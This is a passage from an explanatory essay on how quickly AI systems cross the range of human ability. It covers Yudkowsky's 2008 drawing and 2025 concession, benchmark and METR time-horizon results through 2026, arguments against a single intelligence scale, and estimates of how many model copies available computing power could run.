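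This explanation also gives reason for concern. If human ability is that far above a chimpanzee's, evolution covered a huge distance in a few million years, so intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He admits that chess programs and self-driving cars had not developed that way.

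All these explanations look for the cause in people. Another reader of the essay looks at the programs instead. Early chess programs examined every possible sequence of moves up to some depth. If each position allows about *b* moves, looking *d* moves ahead means examining about *b*ᵈ sequences, and the depth a computer can reach is

*d* = log(number of sequences it can examine) ÷ log *b*.

Computers that double in speed at regular intervals add search depth at a steady rate, which fits the steady rise in chess ratings. AlphaGo needed to examine fewer sequences because it had learned to ignore obviously bad moves. If this explanation is right, chess took fifty years as much because the method was inefficient as because the human range is wide, and systems that learn could cross the range much faster. ImageNet's three years are consistent with that. This explanation is more useful for forecasting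 than the others because it distinguishes past cases that resemble current AI from those that do not.

### Yudkowsky's concession in 2025

Language models provided a new test of the 2008 drawing because they were broad systems rather than programs for a single game. In 2025 an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the idea of a "tiny gap" between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism".

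He qualified this by saying that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He added that AI had arguably reached the "village idiot" level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, in which case the crossing had barely started. He also said he had won a bet on this question, one of the few on which his peers had offered clear odds against him.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had conceded too much. They argued that the drawing showed how much room there is above Einstein, not how long AI would take to get there, and that nothing language models had done could shrink that room. This is a fair reading of the 2008 essay, since the lines in it have no dates. But Yudkowsky confirmed in the same discussion that he had meant time, and that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

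People also remembered the old forecasts differently. In a 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had expected a sudden increase in AI's ability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Someone who had worked at his research institute recalled colleagues expecting AI to go from almost no intellectual ability to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. By that standard, even a few years is slow. But those forecasts were mainly about a system that had begun to improve itself, and no model in 2025 was doing that without people. The concession is about the distance between two levels of apparent ability, and the forecasts about self-improvement remain untested.

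Others who replied blamed the way developers build language models. Most of the text a model learns to imitate is by ordinary people, so a single training run can take it from random output to roughly an ordinary person's level in a few months. Far less writing shows how an exceptional thinker works, and improvement beyond the ordinary level depends on new research and better data. If so, imitation causes the slow part of the crossing, and a machine that learned another way might still pass through the human range quickly.

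A related suggestion is that models make up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge. They need many more examples than a person does to learn a new concept, but they have seen enough examples to compete with people. If extra knowledge improves performance more slowly than extra intelligence would, AI would take longer to cross the human range than Yudkowsky expected, even if the difference between two human brains is small. One participant doubted that anyone has shown machines to be worse learners in principle. A game-playing program may learn less than a person from its first thousand games, but it can easily play millions against itself, so developers have had little reason to make it learn from fewer.

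Both suggestions accept the drawing and explain why the delay doesn't count against it, which makes them hard to test. But if the imitation account is right, progress should slow down once models reach the level of the people they imitate, unless developers find something other than human writing to train them on.

### Test scores since 2025

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems, contains research-level problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem in it that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it was too easy to distinguish the best models. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from the Chinese technology publication QbitAI, gives these figures.

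ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that people could solve every environment while leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted that month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

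Each of these rises took 14 months or less, but neither is a crossing from the worst human to the best. Most adults would score zero on Tier 4, so a model with 5% was already ahead of nearly everyone at that kind of mathematics, and the rise to 97.6% happened near the top of the human range or above it. ARC-AGI-3 covers the lower end, because people can solve its environments. A perfect score shows that a model has caught up with people on this test, but is little evidence of whether it could outdo the most talented of them. The two results cannot be combined into a full crossing, because the tests measure different abilities.

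Test scores also don't come in equal units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI ability on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. When most of a test's problems are of similar difficulty, a small improvement can carry a model past nearly all of them at once, but a large improvement may add only a few points if the last few problems are much harder. The setup matters too, since GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 30 points apart even though the model was the same.

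Elo ratings avoid part of this problem, because they place people and programs on one scale according to who wins. AI Impacts could therefore say roughly when a chess program passed a beginner and when it passed the champion. Most tests of language models have at most one or two human scores, which is too few to locate the bottom and top of the human range.

### The length of task AI can finish

METR uses a unit that is easier to compare across tests: how long a task takes a person. Its original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays experts to attempt them, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve to the agents' success rate. If *t* is the time experts need, the curve can be written as

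P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. It equals *h* ÷ 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of *h* if β is 1.

A time horizon describes task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

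Kwa, West and colleagues estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that the 50% horizon of leading models was around 50 minutes. By the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. That January, Cotra forecast that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, was then measured at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra conceded that her forecast was much too conservative. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 12-hour estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the tasks available.

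METR added much longer tasks for its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier figures fit this rate well, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months over the 20 months between the two publications.

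The speed of the trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The data on human times are especially weak for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, 31 of the tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. Most of the human times in the November update are also estimates.

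Even an accurate time horizon would not show how long AI took to cross the human range. METR ranks tasks by how long skilled professionals take to finish them. A beginner might never finish some of the two-hour tasks, so a model's progress along the scale does not show when it passed beginners, average programmers or the best programmers. Equal multiples of task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

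A participant in the 2025 discussion challenged the imitation account by pointing out that METR's time horizons had kept growing smoothly, and if anything faster, after developers stopped relying mainly on larger amounts of human text. A defender of the account replied that this missed the point, since one training run takes a model to an ordinary person's level within months, while each later advance needs new research. But METR's figures don't show the predicted slowdown, and the horizons have kept doubling since that discussion, which makes a slowdown harder to believe in, at least for software.

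### Whether the verdict has changed

During the 2025 discussion, someone asked whether it was too early to call the drawing a mistake. The best language models had barely reasoned before December 2024, and within eight months two of them had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If models surpassed human understanding in another couple of years, the drawing would seem very accurate in hindsight.

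Progress in mathematics since then supports this. If we count from GPT-4o or o1, as Yudkowsky does, AI took about two years to go from the bottom of the human range to solving nearly all of a research-level test. That is slower than the weeks or hours discussed in the 2008 debate, so his concession about the most extreme forecasts still stands. But it is far quicker than the decades that chess, Go and draughts took. Predicting the pace of AI mathematics from the board games would have produced a larger error, in years, than predicting it from the drawing.

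Outside such fields, machines have not finished crossing the human range. Epoch AI found its evidence of faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, so a model does not need an exceptional person's work to imitate. Models have improved fastest where something other than human writing can guide them, which is consistent with part of the imitation account.

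METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse at these. In one, they had to design new tests of AI that METR's staff could use in their research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff considered none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year before every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet how fast models are improving at them.

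Results on ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The investor and writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He estimates that the horizon at 80% reliability is about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and nine minutes for Google's. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The extrapolation adds uncertainty, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

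There is still no crossing time for general ability. The times for individual tasks range from about two years to about fifty. The recent ones are the better guide to systems built in the same way, but they could overestimate the time left on tasks where machines are still crossing the human range. AI Impacts cautions that past crossings are a weaker guide to the future if AI starts to improve itself, and people did nearly all the research behind the crossings in its case studies.

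## Uneven abilities and the trouble with a single scale

Chess ratings put people and programs on one scale, but no such scale covers everything a mind can do. Placing a machine between a chimpanzee and a person requires combining all its abilities into a single measure. This is hard for language models, which can write essays but have no hands and retain little of what happens to them.

### The case against a linear scale

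Older writing on AI usually treats intelligence as a line. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected in 2005 that narrow AI would gradually broaden until it was as flexible as a person. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a machine that starts far below the human baseline, reaches the level of one person, then of all humanity combined, and finally goes far beyond it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, calls this the linear model. The model describes how minds rank, not how fast they improve, but forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence depend on it because they require intelligence to be a quantity that can be plotted.

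Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that the human standard keeps moving, since chess mastery was considered a peak of intelligence until machines achieved it. The standard is also vague. Suppose somebody sorts all mental work into types, gives each type a weight, scores a machine on every one and calculates an overall intelligence of 3.56. Other types and weights would be about as reasonable and could give a very different number. It is also not obvious why people should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and people have weaknesses too, such as slow arithmetic and a very limited working memory.

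These problems would matter less if a single underlying ability led to success at every task, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. Language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests, but this does not show that they match people in general, because a high score may go with other abilities in people but not in a different kind of mind. Isolated failures are equally weak evidence about general ability. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, as do people who are fooled by an optical illusion.

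Current chatbots fit a category that the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" systems, which exceed people at some things and fall far short at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find the idea behind the word deeply problematic, and they prefer "strange intelligence". They expect AI to become broadly capable without passing through a phase in which its range of abilities resembles a person's. A defender of a human-level line could reply that a machine could be at human level overall with an unfamiliar mix of strengths, just as hikers can reach the three-quarter mark of a mountain by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that overall ability has no well-defined equivalent of a summit or a three-quarter mark.

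The argument rules out a precise ranking of all minds, but some minds can still be compared. A system that does every task at least as well as another, and some tasks better, ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. A machine that was better than chimpanzees and worse than people at everything would therefore rank between them, but no known system fits that description. Even the chatbots of 2023 knew more languages than any person, yet they could not climb a tree, as chimpanzees can. The looser description, a system that does *most* kinds of task worse than a competent adult, can still be true of a real machine, but only relative to a list of tasks.

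A single number also works better for comparing similar machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which many abilities of AI systems rose together with the computing power used to train them. Even so, the order of the leading models depends on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167.

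### Mathematics and other discoveries

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI ability at or above the top of the human range. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

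METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, from August, had already counted three problems on well-known lists that AI helped to settle in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to it in three or more dimensions.

The same survey found that AI's effects were uneven even among fields where answers are easy to check. Reported security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from six in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of those. The chess program Stockfish, by contrast, kept improving by about 50 Elo points a year, with no gain credited to AI, and the best known bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices showed no sign of faster progress. METR suggests several causes, including how much money people spend on each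 problem, how well the problem suits language models and how much companies keep secret.

### Knowledge and learning efficiency

A system's knowledge is what it can already draw on, while its learning efficiency is how little experience it needs to do something new. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is flexible reasoning about new problems. A student who has memorised past examination papers may score as well as one who understands the subject, as long as the questions are familiar. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills.

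The description of language models as rich in knowledge and poor at learning from few examples, reasonable in 2025, is now out of date for at least one kind of learning. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to discover even the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models of spring 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

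The 37-point gap between the setups suggests that much of the model's remaining difficulty lay in retaining what it had worked out rather than in working it out. However, ARC Prize warns that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn Astra's record scores owe much to heavy prompt optimisation. A small game with fixed rules is also much easier to learn than a trade.

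### Learning on the job

In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 did worst at keeping what it learns from one day to the next. Developers compensate by giving a model a very long text to work from, such as an entire set of program files, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long texts are an expensive substitute for memory that fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

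Nobody has officially repeated the tests on newer models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still showed only the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The recent evidence is indirect. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on why people still won't call GPT-6 an AGI, says that Astra invented its own notation for unfamiliar games but discarded it after use, so nothing carried over to later tasks. The six models that fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's test may have failed for reasons other than memory. METR (2026) judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

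### Long work without supervision

The best models can now finish, about half the time, software tasks that take a person a working week, but reliability falls off unevenly. Huxiu gives second-hand figures from September, before METR's latest update: 12 hours of work at 50% reliability and only 70 minutes at 80%. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the second figure would be

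12 hours × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 3.9 hours.

The much lower figure suggests that task length is only part of the problem. The model fails at some fairly short tasks but completes others that are far longer. If that is right, an employer cannot tell from a task's length alone whether the model will complete it.

One possible cause is poor self-monitoring. People who are failing often notice and change their approach, so their mistakes do not always accumulate. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes the programming agent Claude Code repeatedly failing to produce chess endgame positions. It kept using the same poor strategy, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked which positions were valid. This is a single case, but it shows how a system with superhuman coding skill can fail at something that a much weaker programmer would fix.

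Huxiu also describes an AI running a San Francisco shop that lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily. Many new shops run by people also lose money, so these mistakes are better evidence of the AI's abilities than the loss itself.

### Physical skill

Chilson and Schwitzgebel list manual dexterity among the things AI still struggles with, but give no measurement, and the best-known scoring schemes for general intelligence largely omit physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure only mental ability. Lassiter and Bent explain that in Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required. Driving is better measured, since the self-driving car company Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. Claims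 that AI has reached human level therefore usually refer only to work that can be done at a desk.

### Turning a profile into a level

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed a scheme, often called "Levels of AGI", that was an early attempt to turn an uneven profile of abilities into a level. Its table, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, places the narrow game programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo at the 99th percentile of skilled adults and marks that level as not yet achieved by general systems. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update rates current systems as "emerging" rather than "competent" AGI. According to Lassiter and Bent, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality instead.

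The scheme's successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single level with separate results for ten cognitive faculties, including perception, learning, attention and social cognition. It proposes testing AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on the same unpublished tasks, then reporting the percentage of people each system outperforms in each faculty.

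The two schemes can give the same machine different ratings. A machine might beat the median adult in nine faculties but fall below the median in learning. If each faculty covers a tenth of all tasks, the machine reaches the median on most tasks and qualifies as "competent" under the 2023 rule. Under the newer approach, it has a significant cognitive weakness and will probably struggle with some ordinary work. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method only with invented systems, and they find large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and self-monitoring. The evidence of weakness in current systems is strongest in two of these areas, learning and self-monitoring.

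Hendrycks and colleagues do produce a total, which makes the effect of the weights easy to see. GPT-5's points out of ten were:

| Ability | Points | Ability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | Storing memories | 0 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | Retrieving memories | 4 |
| Mathematics | 10 | Vision | 4 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 7 | Hearing | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 | Speed | 3 |

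With equal weights, these give a score of 57 out of 100. Someone who mainly wants help with written work might give knowledge, literacy and mathematics 20% each and divide the other 40% equally among the remaining seven. The score becomes 0.2 × (90 + 100 + 100) + (0.4 ÷ 7) × 280 = 74. Someone looking for an employee who learns might give 40% to storing memories and divide the rest equally, for a score of (0.6 ÷ 9) × 570 = 38. Depending on the weights, then, GPT-5 can be anywhere from well under halfway to human level to about three-quarters of the way there.

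Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI, so a system that falls short in any ability with a nonzero weight does not qualify, however the abilities are weighted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems of 2025 do not meet this definition, because it requires parity with humans across the whole profile of abilities. The paper also notes that the definition does not settle whether performance that depends on prompting is enough.

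Adding up points lets strength in one ability compensate for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *s*ₙ*ᵖ*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*),

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores for the separate abilities. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* penalise weak abilities more heavily.

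| How to combine the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0, as a limit) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

(GPT-5's 58% comes from an earlier version of the scores.) Fourati prefers the last row and notes that it is closer to GPT-5's results on an earlier ARC test, though percentages on unrelated scales can easily coincide. The stricter rows also have a technical problem. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39%.

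No average of a system's abilities is correct for all purposes, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect, but a particular use can justify one. If a person checks the work and remembers what happened last week, the system's strengths can make up for its weaknesses, and an ordinary average is reasonable. But if the system works alone for a month, the result may depend on the weakest ability the task requires.

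### Whether the intermediate stage is over

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes current AI as a weak general mind with vast knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a human child. It could recite from more textbooks, but it had plausibly memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns where a child would use fewer, deeper ones. On this view, the intermediate stage is still going on, and nobody knows whether ending it would take a little more computing power, one new idea or several.

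Events since 2025 have weakened the view that AI systems generally lack depth. No textbook contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and memorised patterns help little in a game with unknown rules. A defender of this view can still point to poor memory for experience and poor judgement on long tasks, but these failings are more specific than a general lack of depth.

Others think AI has already reached general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that the evidence for human-level AI was clear. After the release of GPT-6 Astra that September, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. If they are right, the stage between chimpanzee and human ended after only a few years. AGI Society notes that neither executive named a definition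 or a test. It also warns against crediting one system with what several have done. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about how fluids move, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

Whether general AI systems are still below human ability depends on the task. The chatbots of 2023 were below it. The best systems of late 2026 probably are not below human level on short, self-contained written tasks, so the sub-human stage has passed for that kind of work. It continues for work that takes weeks, depends on remembering earlier work or requires physical labour. Jobs usually mix the two kinds of task, which helps to explain how a model can settle a problem that had been open for 167 years and still fall short as an employee.

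In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that people are specialists who mistake their own range for generality because they cannot see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can play far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

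They also argue that specialized systems will outperform general ones, and that the AI that predicts protein structures should not be the one that does the laundry. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every possible problem. But people care about a small and related set of problems, and the theorem does not prevent one system from being good at all of them. The Riemann proof also counts against their claim, because a general-purpose model produced it.

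Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming instead for an AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. By that measure, the intermediate stage is a list of the skills that machines still learn more slowly than people, rather than a period that AI as a whole passes through. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 remove small games from that list. Goldfeder and colleagues offer no comparable test for jobs that take people months to learn.

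## How many copies could run, and what numbers can make up for

An employer whose AI system fails at half of its longer tasks could try running more copies of it. Whether that helps depends on how many copies the available chips can run and on what many imperfect copies can do that one cannot.

### Why training pays for so many copies

The owner of a trained model can run a new copy simply by loading its file onto more chips. The chips that trained the model can run many copies, because training uses far more computing power than running does. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each about three-quarters of a word on average. For every token of training text, the chips do roughly six arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the file. To produce a token afterwards, they need only about two. Suppose a model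 has *P* parameters and trains on *D* tokens over *T* seconds, and each copy then writes *r* tokens a second. The training chips do 6*PD*/*T* operations a second, and a copy needs 2*Pr*, so the same chips can run

copies = (6*PD* ÷ *T*) ÷ 2*Pr* = 3*D* ÷ (*T* × *r*).

The number of copies a developer can run on its training chips doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because a bigger model needs proportionally more chips both to train and to run. A developer that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens of text in 100 days could run about 520,000 copies at once on the same chips, with each copy processing ten tokens a second.

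In a similar estimate from 2023, Davidson calculated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that had trained it. He assumed that each later generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text, which gave three million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. The count grows only tenfold each generation because, under the formula, the extra text raises it but the extra parameters do not.

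The formula is rough. When a model is generating text, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they do fewer useful operations a second than in training. This would lower the count. But developers now also train models by trial and error on problems, which takes additional chips and would raise the count.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects numbers of the same order. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it on the clusters projected for about 2027, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He adds that a copy may work more slowly than this when it has to wait for the physical world or for the software it uses.

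### Three ways of counting

Every estimate of how many copies could run divides the available computing power by the amount one copy needs. The estimates differ in what they use for these two quantities.

The largest well-known estimate comes from Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky imagines AI arriving around 2036 that could do any job a person can do remotely. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The same amount of computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run some 300 million copies for one year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He thinks the copies could soon earn enough to rent the hardware for billions more.

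In October 2025 Epoch AI started instead from the chips OpenAI already had. It estimated that the company used the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to run models rather than train them. Those chips could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch checked this against an estimate of usage. ChatGPT was sending about four billion messages a day, and if the average message took 4,000 tokens and other customers added a quarter, the total was 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

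The harder step is deciding how many tokens make up a day's work, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. The first starts from human thought, which runs at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million "digital workers". The second starts from GPT-5, which typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so a full day's work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens. By that measure, OpenAI could run between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

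| Estimate | Computing power | What one unit needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for GPT-4 | 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second | 10¹³ operations a second | 300,000 copies |
| Cold Takes, for about 2036 | 10³⁰ operations in total | 10¹⁴ operations a second | 300 million copies for a year |
| Epoch AI, for OpenAI in 2025 | 19 trillion tokens a day | 0.24 to 8 million tokens a day | 7 million workers |

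The figure of 7 million covers only tasks that AI could already do. GPT-5 could not do many parts of ordinary jobs however many tokens it used, so the figure is not equivalent to 7 million employees. The number of workers the chips could match also varies by task. GPT-5 can translate a page in far fewer tokens than a person would need to think it through, so the same chips would count as many more translators than programmers.

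One comparison in the estimate is also inconsistent. Epoch AI divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, taken as 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets only about 100,000 workers. It calls this around 500 times smaller than its own figure, but 100,000 is 70 times smaller than 7 million. A factor of 500 would require about 50 million workers, which is closer to the 80 million estimated from thinking speed.

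One running copy can also equal more or less than one worker in this sense. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, 4.4 million copies are running at any moment, and each produces as many tokens in 24 hours as 18 people do by thinking for a working day. On the software measure, the same copy equals between half a worker and five workers.

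### The count in 2026 and after

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reported in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had roughly tripled every year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. Another year of the same growth would raise the number of workers from 7 million to about 21 million by the autumn of 2026, if the newer models needed as much computing per token as GPT-5 and used as many tokens per task. Neither condition is certain, and models that reason for longer use more tokens.

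OpenAI owns only a fraction of the world's AI chips. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated the global stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, doubling about every seven months. If all those chips ran a model like GPT-5 as efficiently as OpenAI's did, they could do the work of about 220 million people on the tasks the model can do. That is an upper limit for early 2026, because developers also need chips for training and experiments.

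Projections further ahead depend less on the number of chips than on how much computing power each copy will need. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. Finishing that run in 100 days would require chips that together perform 2.3 × 10²² operations a second. The table shows how many copies those chips could run under different assumptions.

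| Assumption about one copy | Operations a second | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs rise as fast as training costs have since GPT-4 | 10¹⁷ | 230,000 |
| It needs as much as a human brain | 10¹⁵ | 23 million |
| It needs what Karnofsky assumed | 10¹⁴ | 230 million |
| It costs as much per token as GPT-5 and writes ten tokens a second | 3 × 10¹² | 7.7 billion |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of more than 30,000 for the same chips. Falling prices for a given level of ability favour the higher results. But a system below human level may need many more tokens than a person to finish the same work, because it has to correct its mistakes. If it needed a thousand times as many, the 7.7 billion copies would do the work of 7.7 million people.

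Even the low figures are large compared with the groups of people who do specialised work. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total. A few hundred thousand copies would outnumber those employees many times over, but would not necessarily be able to replace them.

### Yudkowsky's ranking

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that running more minds is the least valuable use of computing power. He was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had modelled an economy of software copies of human brains that grows by running more of them. Yudkowsky thought the model left out better uses of the same computers. He summarised his view as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality", meaning that more minds help less than larger or faster ones, which help less than better-designed ones. One of his arguments was that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual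 output.

He ranks speed above quantity because a fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking turns, while several slow ones cannot always do the work of a fast one. Some steps have to wait for the result of the step before. Programmers say that nine women can't have a baby in one month. The same limit can be written as a formula. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in order and *n* workers divide the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

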